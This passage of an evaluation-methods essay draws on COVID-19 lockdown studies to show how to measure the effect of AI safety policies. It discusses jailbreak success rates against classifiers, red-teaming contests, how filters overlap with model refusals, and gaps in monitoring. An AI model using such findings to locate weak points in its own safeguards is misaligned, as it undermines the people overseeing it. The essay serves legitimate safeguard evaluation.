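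Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, but its R also fell below 1. The published model explained this by estimating that banning public events cut transmission by 71% in Sweden but by less than 2% in the other ten countries. Gustafsson, Jaldén and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifiability issues in estimating the impact of interventions on Covid-19 spread* that this would have been very lucky, since every country where lockdown was effective imposed one, and the only country without one had another measure that worked nearly as well there and almost nowhere else. More likely, the model attributed the fall in R to whichever measure came last.

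The answer for Sweden also depended on small decisions about how to code its policies. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and successive versions of the model used different dates for the "events ban". Swedish high schools moved online while primary schools stayed open, which could be coded as a school closure or not. Gustafsson and colleagues report that these choices determined whether the model attributed the effect to school closure, the events ban or the encouragement of social distancing.

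They also criticise the model's prior, the assumption about likely effect sizes that a Bayesian analysis starts from. They calculate that the prior density was about 28,000 times higher for one large effect and several tiny ones than for the same total effect spread evenly. That ratio overstates the bias somewhat, because there are many more ways to spread an effect fairly evenly than to concentrate it in one measure. But when the data fit both patterns about equally well, a prior of this shape will favour attributing most of the effect to one measure.

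Flaxman and colleagues published a reply to their critics in *Nature* later in 2020. Their original paper had already reported a check in which the effect of lockdown could differ freely between countries, and the effect remained large in all of them. This makes it less likely that a few badly hit countries drove the result. It does little to separate the effect of lockdown from the effect of its timing, since lockdown was usually the last measure introduced in each country. Neither side doubted that the measures together had reduced the spread of the virus.

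### Caution that nobody ordered

Voluntary caution is harder to separate from the effects of the orders, because it tends to rise at the same time and for the same reason. Pawson (2020) notes in *The coronavirus response* that British schools reported a significant decline in attendance before the government closed them. Philippe Lemoine, a critic of lockdowns, argued that most studies of the restrictions don't adequately account for voluntary caution. He reanalysed an American study that had tried to, and found that its results changed under other reasonable versions of the model. He also tested a simpler version of the model, which did badly on simulated data even in favourable conditions. His placebo tests showed that it could easily find effects that weren't there.

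In *Struggling to estimate the effects of policies on coronavirus outcomes*, the statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with Lemoine's general point, though he had not read either analysis in detail. He gave the example of New York, where many parents were already keeping their children home and many teachers did not plan to come in, so closing the schools was partly a way to coordinate what people were doing anyway. He still saw value in numerical estimates because governments have to choose some policy.

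Researchers can try to account for voluntary caution by comparing countries that had strict orders with countries that had lighter ones. *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) quotes a ten-country study that compared eight countries with Sweden and South Korea, which had no mandatory stay-at-home orders or business closures. The study found no clear, significant extra benefit from the stricter measures in any of the eight. The measures may still have had an effect, because two comparison countries are very few, and the comparison removes the effect of voluntary caution only if people in France, for example, would have been about as careful as Swedes or South Koreans.

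There is also evidence that caution and lighter measures were often not enough to bring R below 1. *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2* found that R was still significantly above 1 before lockdown in 15 of 19 European countries, and already significantly below 1 in Denmark and Germany. R still had to fall further in those 15 countries, but it may already have been falling when lockdown began and might have gone below 1 a little later without it.

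Post and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by leaving the policy dates out of the model. They estimated daily transmission in seven countries, found the days on which it dropped, and only then compared those days with the dates of the measures. Most drops came within a day of some measure. In Spain, the estimated transmission rate fell from 3.14 to 1.18 around the time that the worst-hit regions closed schools and banned events, and to 0.48 about a week after the national lockdown. Italy also had a large drop almost a week after its lockdown, around the time the government sent more police and the army to enforce it. A model that allowed changes only on the official dates would have missed that delay. The method still can't separate the effect of an order from the effect of public alarm that peaked on the same day, and the researchers assumed that transmission never rose during the period.

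### More countries, and two teams' data

Later studies used more countries, which helps separate the effects of measures if governments introduce them in different orders. Banholzer, van Weenen and colleagues (2021) covered seven measures in 20 countries in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*. Eight of them collected and checked the policy dates, asking local residents or native speakers about unclear legal terms in some countries. Where regions acted separately, the team recorded the share of the population under each measure. They also let effects build up over three days.

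| Measure | Estimated cut in new infections | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large gatherings | 37% | 21% to 50% |
| Venue closure | 18% | −4% to 40% |
| School closure | 17% | −2% to 36% |
| Border closure | 10% | −2% to 21% |
| Ban on small gatherings | 9% | −4% to 23% |
| Stay-at-home order | 4% | −6% to 17% |
| Work-from-home order | 1% | −8% to 12% |
| All seven together | 67% | 64% to 71% |

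Only the ban on large gatherings has an interval that excludes zero. Banholzer and colleagues suggest this is partly because governments tended to leave more time between it and other measures than they did with school and venue closures. They also report being at least 97% sure that five of the seven measures reduced infections. But their prior gave each measure a 90% chance of doing so. If those chances are independent, the prior alone makes it 97% likely that at least five did, so the data may have added very little to that claim.

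Different definitions explain only part of the gap between the 4% effect for stay-at-home orders and the 81% effect for lockdown. Banholzer and colleagues explain that "lockdown" in the earlier study combined several measures that their own study separated, such as venue closures, bans on small gatherings and stay-at-home orders. But their estimates for those three combine to only about 28%, and even all seven of their measures together fall short of 81%.

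Brauner and colleagues had published a similar analysis in *Science*, with a different set of countries and somewhat different definitions. Banholzer and colleagues ran both teams' models on both teams' data, which gave four estimates for each measure that appeared in both:

| Data | Model | School closure | Stay-at-home order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brauner | Brauner | 38% | 13% |
| Brauner | Banholzer | 23% | 12% |
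| Banholzer | Brauner | 7% | 5% |
| Banholzer | Banholzer | 17% | 4% |

Changing the data cut the estimate for stay-at-home orders by more than half, while changing the model made almost no difference. Both changes affected the estimate for school closures. The definitions of school closure also differed, since Brauner's figure covers schools and universities together, because that team could not separate them, and Banholzer's refers to primary schools. Banholzer and colleagues concluded that, over all the measures, the choice of countries and definitions influenced the results more than the details of the model did.

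Measures that fit the same careful definition could still differ in practice. Pawson compares the policing of two lockdowns that Flaxman and colleagues had treated as the same measure. Police in England and Wales were supposed to talk to people, explain the risks and encourage them to go home, using force only as a last resort. France required people to carry a form stating why they were out, and its police made about 19 million checks in eight weeks. Averaging these two versions of one policy has the same drawbacks as averaging two versions of a safety framework.

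### Estimating the effect of sets of measures

Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, did not try to isolate single measures. They divided the time from March 2020 to the arrival of the Omicron variant in November 2021 into 28 periods, each with its own set of measures, and estimated the effect of each set as a whole:

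effectiveness = 1 − (observed R / R expected without measures)

The expected R is the counterfactual, and it was built from separate evidence. It started at 2, the value seen before 1 March 2020. It was then raised as more transmissible variants spread, lowered in summer, and reduced by the share of people who were immune, which was estimated from blood surveys, case counts and vaccination records.

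Suppose that R without measures was 2 in early 2020. Since then, a variant 34% more transmissible than the original, like Alpha, has taken over, 15% of people are immune, and the observed R is 1.1. Leaving out the season, R without measures would now be 2 × 1.34 × 0.85 = 2.28, so the measures have cut transmission by 1 − 1.1/2.28 = 52%. Comparing the observed R with the early 2020 value would give 45%, because it ignores the new variant's higher transmissibility.

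Backer and colleagues estimated effectiveness at about 50% in the first wave and again in the lockdown of early 2021. The estimate dropped to around zero in the summer of 2020, but so few patients were in hospital that the uncertainty range at one point ran from −50% to 100%. It fell below zero in July 2021, when nightclubs reopened. People were probably mixing more than they had in early March 2020, and the method counts all such changes in behaviour as part of the measures' effect, so the negative estimate presumably does not mean that the remaining rules made things worse. The 2021 lockdown was stricter than the first but no more effective, perhaps because people did more than the rules required in 2020, when some shops were open but empty.

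So using sets removes the need to separate the orders from one another, though it doesn't separate them from voluntary caution. When two measures start close together, an overestimate for one goes with an underestimate for the other, and the errors largely cancel in the total. Gustafsson and colleagues calculated that, with the European data, the lowest achievable variance for the combined effect was 6 to 20 times smaller than for single measures. Similarly, in Banholzer's table, the interval for all seven measures combined is 7 points wide, while the narrowest for any single measure is 20. Even the two early studies whose estimates of lockdown's effect differed tenfold imply fairly similar totals, roughly 68% and 86%, if the effects they list are multiplied together.

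An estimate with a narrow interval can still be wrong. Backer and colleagues estimated 50% for the first wave, while other studies estimated 80%. They attribute the difference to the assumed time between one infection and the next, which they set at four days and the other studies set at five to seven. An estimate for the whole package of restrictions is also of little help to a minister deciding whether to reopen schools before restaurants.

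Backer and colleagues divided the pandemic into periods using the Stringency Index from the University of Oxford's policy tracker, which rated the strictness of each country's measures from 0 to 100 between January 2020 and December 2022. They also checked their results against the index, and at 22 of the 27 boundaries between periods, effectiveness moved in the direction that the change in strictness would suggest. A public index lets other researchers apply the same method elsewhere without coding every rule themselves. But a single score can hide changes in policy, since a government that closed schools and reopened shops on the same day could end up with the same score. Researchers therefore need the individual measures behind the score. They also need to know which edition of the record a study used, because a revision that moved the date of Sweden's events ban by 17 days helped to change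 which measure got the credit.

### What carries over to AI policy

An evaluator of AI safeguards can start by estimating the combined effect of all the safeguards a company has in force during a given period, as Backer and colleagues did for Dutch COVID-19 restrictions, by comparing the current model's behavior with and without them. Suppose a model helps with 40 of every 1,000 harmful requests with its safeguards off and 8 with them on, and its successor helps with 60 and 12. The safeguards prevent 80% of the harmful responses in both cases, although the number getting through has risen by half. The comparison needs a new baseline for each model, just as the Dutch estimate needed one for each variant.

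Post's method of hiding the dates is also useful, because companies often change their practices before or after they change the policy text. Someone who hasn't seen the policy dates could mark when a company's incident rate or test results shifted, and a colleague could then compare those points with the policy's version history. If the largest shift came two months before a new framework, the framework's publication probably didn't cause it. Two teams could also code the same policies separately and exchange data and models, as Banholzer and colleagues did with Brauner's. With a dozen companies, this would take little work.

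The COVID-19 studies had other advantages that studies of AI safety policies lack. Banholzer and colleagues had about 3.3 million reported cases, whereas serious AI incidents are rare and there are few companies to study. Epidemiologists also knew roughly how long after infection people fall ill and die, so they could work back from a death to the week of infection. Nobody has a comparable distribution for the time between an AI safety failure and its discovery. Governments also relaxed and reimposed restrictions, so the Dutch study could compare two strict periods, but Anthropic has never reinstated an earlier version of its RSP.

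The largest difference between COVID-19 restrictions and AI safety policies may be in what outsiders can see. Governments announced their orders, and researchers could use phone location data and surveys asking people how many others they had met to check how the public responded. Outsiders had no comparable way to see that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractor traffic.

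## Getting evidence from experiments and re-runs

An AI company can apply two rules at the same time and choose at random who comes under each, which governments found very hard to do in 2020. If a new model comes out or attackers become more active, the change affects both groups, so the difference between them still reflects the rules. The evaluator only has to wait for enough events to compare, not for a long period in which nothing else changes.

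Suppose an old filter fails on a share p₁ of harmful requests and a new one on a share p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% test, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the failure rates are 4% and 2%, n is about 1,140 harmful requests per group. A service that receives 1,000 such requests a day would have enough for both groups within three days, far less time than any version of Anthropic's RSP has lasted. Catastrophes, however, are too rare to study this way.

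Running both sides of a comparison at the same time matters even for automated tests. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how well filters protect AI models and found that results drifted by up to 10 percentage points between collection dates. An evaluator who tested the old filter in March and the new one in May could mistake a drift of that size for an improvement.

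### Random and staggered rollout

The simplest experiment gives a new safeguard to randomly chosen users. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes a controlled experiment, with 893 participants from seven Reddit communities, on a chatbot that talks to people who post toxic comments. The researchers had contacted the moderators of 58 communities. Moderators who welcome an experiment may run unusual communities, so even a sound result from these seven might not hold elsewhere.

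How effective an intervention looks also depends on which outcome the experiment measures. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), 45 frequent chatbot users spent two weeks with a browser extension that flagged worrying chatbot behaviour. Nearly all said it made them more aware of potential harms, but the measured changes in their trust and behaviour were more mixed.

Randomising by user fails when users can move between groups. An attacker who meets the stronger filter can open another account and may get the weaker filter. A company can randomise whole organisations or internal teams instead, but then it has fewer independent observations. With 20 teams of 50 people and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates' outcomes, the 1,000 people provide about as much information as 290 independent people (1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.05)).

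A staggered rollout resembles companies adopting a policy at different times, except that teams get the safeguard in random order. It suits measures that a company may be unable to introduce everywhere at once, such as closer monitoring of AI agents. It works less well if teams change their habits before they get the safeguard, or if the effect takes longer to appear than the rollout lasts.

Some safeguards are too important to withhold for an experiment. A responsible company would not switch off its bioweapon filters for a random tenth of its users. It can still compare two filters that it considers good enough, or add a new layer for half its users while keeping the existing filters for everyone.

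### Keeping some people under the old rules

US welfare policy in the 1990s shows how a government can keep a comparison group while it changes the rules. States that wanted to depart from the federal rules for Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), then the main cash welfare programme, needed waivers. Congress had created the waiver power in 1962 by adding a few words to the Social Security Act, according to *Presidential Address*, a history of this research. ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department, explains that each waiver required that the new programme not cost the federal government more and that the state hire a third party to evaluate the programme's effects.

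In the strongest evaluations, a randomly chosen group of families stayed under the old rules while others moved to the new ones. Both groups experienced the same economic changes, so evaluators could not mistake a fall in unemployment for an effect of the reform. Officials could also use data from the families under the old rules to estimate what those rules would have cost.

These experiments were vulnerable to further changes in policy. In 1996, Congress replaced AFDC. Iowa later released its control families from the old rules, after up to three and a half years under them. By then only 28% of the control group were still on welfare, and nobody tried to tell those who had left that their status had changed. The comparison probably stayed informative for a while, because the effects of several years under different rules would not disappear immediately. Critics also questioned the value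 of comparing reforms with a system that few people wanted back. The comparison could still show whether the reforms had helped, but it was less useful for choosing between two new programmes.

Platform trials in medicine deal with that problem by letting the options change during the trial. RECOVERY, a trial of COVID-19 treatments, randomly assigned hospital patients to one or more treatments in addition to usual care, and added and dropped treatments as results came in. All the treatments shared one control group. *Borrowing Concurrent Information from Non-Concurrent Control to Enhance Statistical Efficiency* lists ten treatments that the trial tested, including dexamethasone and aspirin.

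Suppose a treatment joins such a trial in its second year. Control patients who enrolled after then are concurrent controls, and those who enrolled earlier are non-concurrent. Using both gives more statistical power, but *Developing generic templates to shape the future* warns that the patients, the disease, the standard of care or the way doctors assess outcomes may have changed since the earlier patients enrolled. AI has similar problems because the users, attacks, models and tests all change.

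*Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials* notes that statisticians disagree about whether the earlier controls are worth including. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* examines one remedy, which is to estimate a separate baseline for each period. This helps only if changes over time affected the treated and control groups in the same way. For instance, the adjustment would be wrong if attackers learned to beat the old filter but not the new one.

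Companies often start a rollout with a few users and then expand it, which can mislead them even when they assign users at random throughout. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* describes the bias that results when conditions and the share of people in each group both change. In an invented example, a new filter makes no difference at all, but an attack campaign ends after the first week:

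| | Share of users with new filter | Harmful replies per 1,000 requests, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 10% | 40 |
| Week 2 | 50% | 20 |

If the two weeks have equal traffic, combining them gives 23 harmful replies per 1,000 requests with the new filter and 33 with the old one. The new filter looks 29% better only because most of its traffic came from the quiet week. Comparing the two filters within each week gives the correct result, that there is no difference between them.

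### Taking one safeguard away in a test

A company can remove a safeguard in a test environment without affecting the public. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) used 32,555 conversations between simulated teenagers and 18 chatbots to test a prompt that told the chatbot to take into account that the user was a teenager. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety checks without the prompt and 24.9% with it, a relative drop of 42%. The conversations were based on only 106 scenarios, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated conversations would. Real teenagers may also behave differently from simulated ones.

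Anthropic tested its first-generation Constitutional Classifiers in a similar way. These filters are trained on examples generated from written rules about what a model may help with. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that they cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. *Exstill* (2026), a processor-design paper that summarises the 2025 study, adds that the test used 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks. The classifiers also raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

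A removal test measures what a safeguard adds to the others in place, which can differ greatly from what it does alone. Suppose two filters each catch 90 of 100 attacks, including 85 that both catch. Together they stop 95. Removing either one lets through only five more attacks, so each looks nearly useless, but removing both lets through 95 more. The evaluator needs to test all four combinations before telling a company that it can drop one.

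The model itself is also a safeguard, because it refuses many harmful requests without help. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found, in one set of tests, that four filters together caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. This held in every category of harm, with ratios from 1.13 to 1.88. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests, and a filter catches 60% of those and 40% of the other 50. The filter catches 50 requests in total, but the model would have refused 30 of them anyway, so harmful answers fall from 50 to 30, a cut of 40%.

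Zhang and colleagues separated the filter's refusals from the model's by counting the fixed message that a filter sends when it blocks something. Under realistic conditions, one filter blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 attacks and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the filter produced 41–45% of the refusals. Its share was 0% when it could not read the harmful content and 99% when the testers gave it the plain request behind a disguised one, which no filter in real use would see. Re-scoring another defence with only the information available to it in practice cut its largest measured benefit from 63 points to 3.

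Measuring the filter's effect requires a run without it, not just the share of refusals, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. In one comparison, a filter cut the success rate of attacks from 60% to 2% on a model that answered most of the requests, and from 6% to 0% on a model that already refused nearly all of them. Differences like this are another reason to measure a new baseline for each model.

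Anthropic accidentally left its bioweapon filters off for contractor traffic. After discovering the gap, it had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything users typed on those platforms during the affected period. The Next Web reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate testing. The review is useful evidence about what happened on those platforms, but the lapse was a poor experiment on the filters because contractors differ from the public and nobody had chosen them at random. Anthropic could learn more by running the filters from that period on the same transcripts to see what they would have blocked.

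### Running old and new safeguards on the same traffic

In a shadow deployment, a new safeguard scores real traffic but its verdicts have no effect on users. Anthropic ran a new generation of its classifiers this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). The new system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

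If the old safeguard scores the same traffic, the evaluator can concentrate on the cases where the two disagree. In an invented example with a million conversations, both filters flag 300, only the old one flags 400 and only the new one flags 200. Human reviewers read the 600 disputed conversations:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only by the old filter | 50 | 350 |
| Flagged only by the new filter | 120 | 80 |

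The new filter catches 70 more harmful conversations and wrongly stops 270 fewer harmless ones. Reviewers never see the conversations that both filters missed, so they should also read a random sample of unflagged traffic. The design also can't show how people would react to the new filter. Attackers often try again in a different way when a request fails, but a shadow filter doesn't block requests, so it can't prompt those new attempts.

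Cunningham and colleagues also used paid testers to compare four generations of classifiers. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when one attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, with each answer containing at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Per 1,000 queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
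| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Reads replies together with requests | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Adds a cheap first screen | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final version has the lowest vulnerability rate, and its computing overhead is only 3.5% of the previous generation's. The evidence for better protection is weaker than the rates suggest because the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally strong, chance would produce a result at least as favourable to the last one about 15% of the time.

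The tests also differed between systems. Between the second and third, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards, and the classifiers protected different Claude models. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found attacks on the third system that worked across all the questions, which no participant in the programme had done.

The refusal rates are also hard to compare because each comes from its system's first week on real traffic, and those weeks were different. The headline comparison is between the new rate of 0.05% and the 0.38% from the 2025 study, a drop of 87%. The drop is only about 32% when the new rate is compared with the 0.073% for Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the previous generation.

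Another part of the same study compares classifiers more fairly. The team ran several of them on about 7,000 stored exchanges by human testers whose work it had not used for training. It set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, so that none could catch more attacks just by refusing more of everything. One classifier reads the model's internal activity and needs very little compute. Its best version let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and combining it with a separate small classifier did better still. But the team chose how to weight each combination using the same exchanges on which it reported the results, which tends to make the combinations look better than they are. Stored attacks also can't adapt to a new defence.

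Companies can compare testing methods in the same way. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares an automated system for finding jailbreaks with the participants in bug bounties on its bioweapon classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026. Both worked on the same eight questions for each of three generations of classifiers, making 24 pairings. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in one. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks to months.

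The 24 results are not independent, because the same questions recur with related classifiers. Even if each question counts as one contest, the system won all eight, which would happen by chance only once in 256 tries. This is strong evidence that the automated system is the better searcher on these questions, but it doesn't show that the classifiers got stronger. To read the new system's results as a trend, the company would first have to link them to older results. Anthropic also set the goal and judged whether it had met it, and its summary doesn't give the system's computing cost.

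Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, objects to a broader conclusion that people draw from such contests, that human testers are becoming dispensable. A contest on a fixed list of harms measures how thoroughly each side searches that list. Neither side gets credit for noticing a danger that the developer left out. People who use AI in different settings from the developer's may be better placed to notice such dangers, but Anthropic's eight questions can't settle whether they are.

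Anthropic also tried an extra check on a sample of its training data, looking for material that conflicted with the principles it sets for Claude. It found that the check caught nothing its existing reviews had missed and stopped running it routinely. A later re-run again flagged nothing. The extra check may have been redundant, or it may have missed the same problems as the other reviews. Planting known problems in the sample would help show which.

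### Applying an old threshold to later models

An evaluator can re-run a decision rule as well as a safeguard. To do this, the evaluator applies the old and new thresholds to the evidence on several models and lists the models on which the verdicts differ. This doesn't require any company to operate under the old rule again.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons makes a good example. The old rule here is version 3.1 (significant help, damage far beyond COVID-19) and the new one is version 3.4 (substitutes for scarce experts, damage at least comparable with COVID-19). The five models are invented:

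| Model | Help it gives | Possible damage | Old rule (3.1) | New rule (3.4) | Do the rules disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Significant | Less than COVID-19 | Not crossed | Not crossed | No |
| B | Significant | Far beyond COVID-19 | Crossed | Not crossed | Yes |
| C | Substitutes for experts | Comparable with COVID-19 | Not crossed | Crossed | Yes |
| D | Significant | Comparable with COVID-19 | Not crossed | Not crossed | No |
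| E | Substitutes for experts | Far beyond COVID-19 | Crossed | Crossed | No |

The revision changed the verdict on the releases of B and C, but a count of crossings would miss this because each rule catches two of the five models. Someone deciding whether the revision was wise can now ask whether B or C would do more harm without the extra protections. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models after a major advance in these capabilities.

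Real models are rarely as easy to classify as those in the table. The original tests may not have measured what the other rule depends on, and "significant" leaves room for judgement. Two people should apply the rules separately, without knowing what the company decided, and the evaluator should report any cases where the two disagree. The company might also have built or released different models if the old rule had stayed in force.

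A re-run shows what a policy's text would have required, which may not be what the company would have done. Zvi expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way around it. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short of the threshold. If he is right, the old and new rules would have led to different decisions less often than the table suggests.

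The same method can compare companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compared the cyber thresholds of three developers and found that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's threshold depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect. No model can be assessed against an Anthropic cyber threshold, because version 2.2 of the RSP left it undecided and version 3.0 dropped the category.

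To put such rules on one scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts, the success rate and the harm per success, both with and without AI. They take the difference and adjust it for how widely the developer releases the model. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, a model raises their success rate from 1% to 3%, and each success costs $500,000. The model then raises annual harm from $5 million to $15 million, an increase of $10 million. If restricted access cuts that increase to a fifth, or $2 million, a limit of $5 million would block public release but allow restricted release. Anterola and colleagues describe their own inputs as illustrative, so an evaluator should vary them and check whether the decision on each model changes.

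### Finding out what changed a company's decisions

These designs test safeguards and decision rules, but they can't show whether a framework changed what a company's leaders decided. A filter may stop 95% of attacks, but the company might have built it without any framework. Anthropic believes the RSP acted as a "forcing function" that helped it coordinate large efforts such as its ASL-3 protections. Researchers can't randomly assign Anthropic to go without an RSP, so checking this claim requires documents and interviews.

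Social scientists call the method process tracing. The researcher sets out rival explanations for a decision, works out what evidence each would have left behind, and then looks for it. Evidence counts for more when one explanation makes it likely and the other makes it unlikely:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the policy mattered / chance if it did not)

Anthropic published a plan for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, including filters that check requests and replies in real time, and deployed them in May 2025. Suppose Anthropic had a 90% chance of publishing such a plan if the RSP drove the work, and a 75% chance if it would have done the work anyway. Someone who started at even odds would then be only 55% confident that the RSP drove the work. An internal memo that delayed a release until the filters were ready, and gave the RSP as the reason, would be much stronger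 evidence. If the chances of such a memo were 60% in the first case and 10% in the second, the memo alone would raise that person's confidence from 50% to 86%.

A missing document can be evidence too. On the same figures, a complete search that found no such memo would lower a 50% probability to 31%. This works only if the researcher can see the whole record, because a company that selects the documents could leave out the awkward ones. Interviews help explain what documents mean, but people may misremember their reasons or prefer to credit a policy they helped write, so it is best to interview them separately and check their accounts against messages from the time.

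Dates can suggest what prompted a decision. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure (as the Office of Rep. Casar noted in its letter) and 15 days after version 3.4 of the RSP took effect. The timing makes OpenAI's disclosure the more likely trigger, but the message ordering the review would be much better evidence.

Outside reviewers sometimes get part of the access this work needs. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed whether Anthropic's account of the risk was sound. The reviewers used a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from its public report. To judge whether the RSP had changed a release, they would also need earlier drafts of the decision, the options that leaders rejected and the reasons those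 leaders gave before they knew the outcome.

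## Revising policies so that their effects can be measured

When a company changes a policy, it could write down much of the evidence that evaluators using process tracing later have to recover from old drafts and messages. Seven steps at the time of a revision would spare them most of that work. Recording what changed takes little effort, but making it possible to tell whether the change worked has a greater downside, because it can mean delaying a safeguard.

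### Recording what changed

The reviser should start by listing every material change and stating whether it strengthens or weakens the policy. Anthropic comes close in the changelog for version 3.4 of its RSP, which lists five changes and explains most of them. The changelog doesn't label each change as strengthening or weakening the policy, so the last column here is an interpretation of the text.

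| Change in version 3.4 | Anthropic's explanation | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Steady or slowing AI progress no longer counts as crossing the automated research threshold, even if AI tools have made it much faster than it would have been | The threshold should capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement | Weaker |
| At least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Report, where previously all regular-clearance staff did | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company | Weaker |
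| A Risk Report can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication | This makes thorough reports easier to produce | Weaker on timeliness |
| Anthropic must disclose, at a high level, when it redacts the public report | Its previous report already did so | Stronger |
| Several outside reviewers may each read different sections | Described as a clarification | Weaker, or unchanged if version 3.3 already allowed it |

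An evaluator can use a list like this to decide which outcomes to watch. Fewer employees now see the full report, so any drop in staff objections to it may be because fewer staff have read it. The provision on disclosing redactions formalizes an existing practice, so there is no reason to expect it to change what Anthropic publishes. Without a list, someone has to trace every commitment from the old text to the new one, as Zhu did with the help of Claude models.

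Writing the entries takes little time. At twenty minutes each, the 86 material changes in the version 3.0 rewrite would take about 29 hours. The bigger drawback is the harm to the company's reputation, since critics can easily quote an entry marked "weaker".

Next, the company should publish a redline, which software can produce in minutes, so that readers can check the list for omissions. After a complete rewrite, a redline marks nearly everything, so a table that matches each old commitment to its successor is more useful. Anthropic now publishes redlines for its smaller revisions, but it published neither a redline nor a table for version 3.0.

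The company should also keep every old version online, marked as superseded and labelled with the dates on which it applied. Readers would then not need to search web archives. This takes little work, and the main risk to the company is that someone will hold it to an old promise. Anthropic's record is mixed. Its website links to every version of the RSP, although the policy only requires the current one to be there. The website also has an archive of past Roadmap goals with their target dates, which makes it harder to drop a missed goal unnoticed. But Anthropic withdrew the first three versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework.

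### What the law requires

Section 22757.12 of California's *Business and Professions Code*, the part of SB 53 that covers revisions, requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". A developer that makes a material modification has 30 days to "clearly and conspicuously publish" the modified framework and a justification. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define "material modification", so developers must decide which edits count. The 30-day window also means that if a compliance framework changed as quickly as version 3.1 of the RSP, which lasted 27 days, the public might first see a version after the company had already replaced it.

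Measure 1.3 in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign the Code to assess their framework at least every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think it has become inadequate or that they are not following it. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The company must give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The Code requires companies to publish only a summarised framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may see less than the AI Office does.

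Zhu argues that both sets of rules should require an enumeration of what changed, commitment by commitment, rather than a justification of why the framework changed. A justification such as "We made our testing rules more flexible so that teams could do better tests" could satisfy the law without telling readers that the interval between tests had doubled. The EU's changelog has to describe how the framework changed, but a general line about more flexible testing might satisfy that requirement too.

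Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list each material change and its direction in a form that readers can check against the text. This would also help auditors, because an auditor who works only from the current text treats every unannounced change as part of the baseline. The AI Office would not need a new law to start measuring how much each company leaves out, since it already receives the updates and changelogs.

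Companies could comply with such a duty in form only, for example, as Zhu notes, by publishing a redline that marks every edit without flagging the material ones. Zhu also suggests that a redline would satisfy the duty "mechanically". That seems too generous, because a redline shows which words changed but often leaves the direction of the change unclear. A regulator should ask for both the list of material changes and the redline, then check a sample. If a company omits 10% of its material changes from the list, a random check of 20 material changes has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of finding at least one omission.

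A harder problem is that a duty to list changes would reward vagueness. A company that promises to test "regularly" can double the time between tests without changing the text of its framework, so it has nothing to list. The duty works best alongside rules that require frameworks to contain specific commitments.

### Planning the comparison in advance

Before a revised policy takes effect, the company should write down what it expects to change, by how much, and how it will measure the result. When Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024, it could have predicted, for example, that the share of tests using basic elicitation techniques would rise from 70% to 100% within two rounds of testing.

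Without a prediction, people can look at the results and choose whichever measure improved. If a company tracks ten independent measures and a revision affects none of them, the chance that at least one will still show a statistically significant change at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%. A company that publishes a prediction may be wrong in public, and its staff may work towards the measure at the expense of safety. If the prediction would help attackers, the company can publish a hash of the document now and the document itself later.

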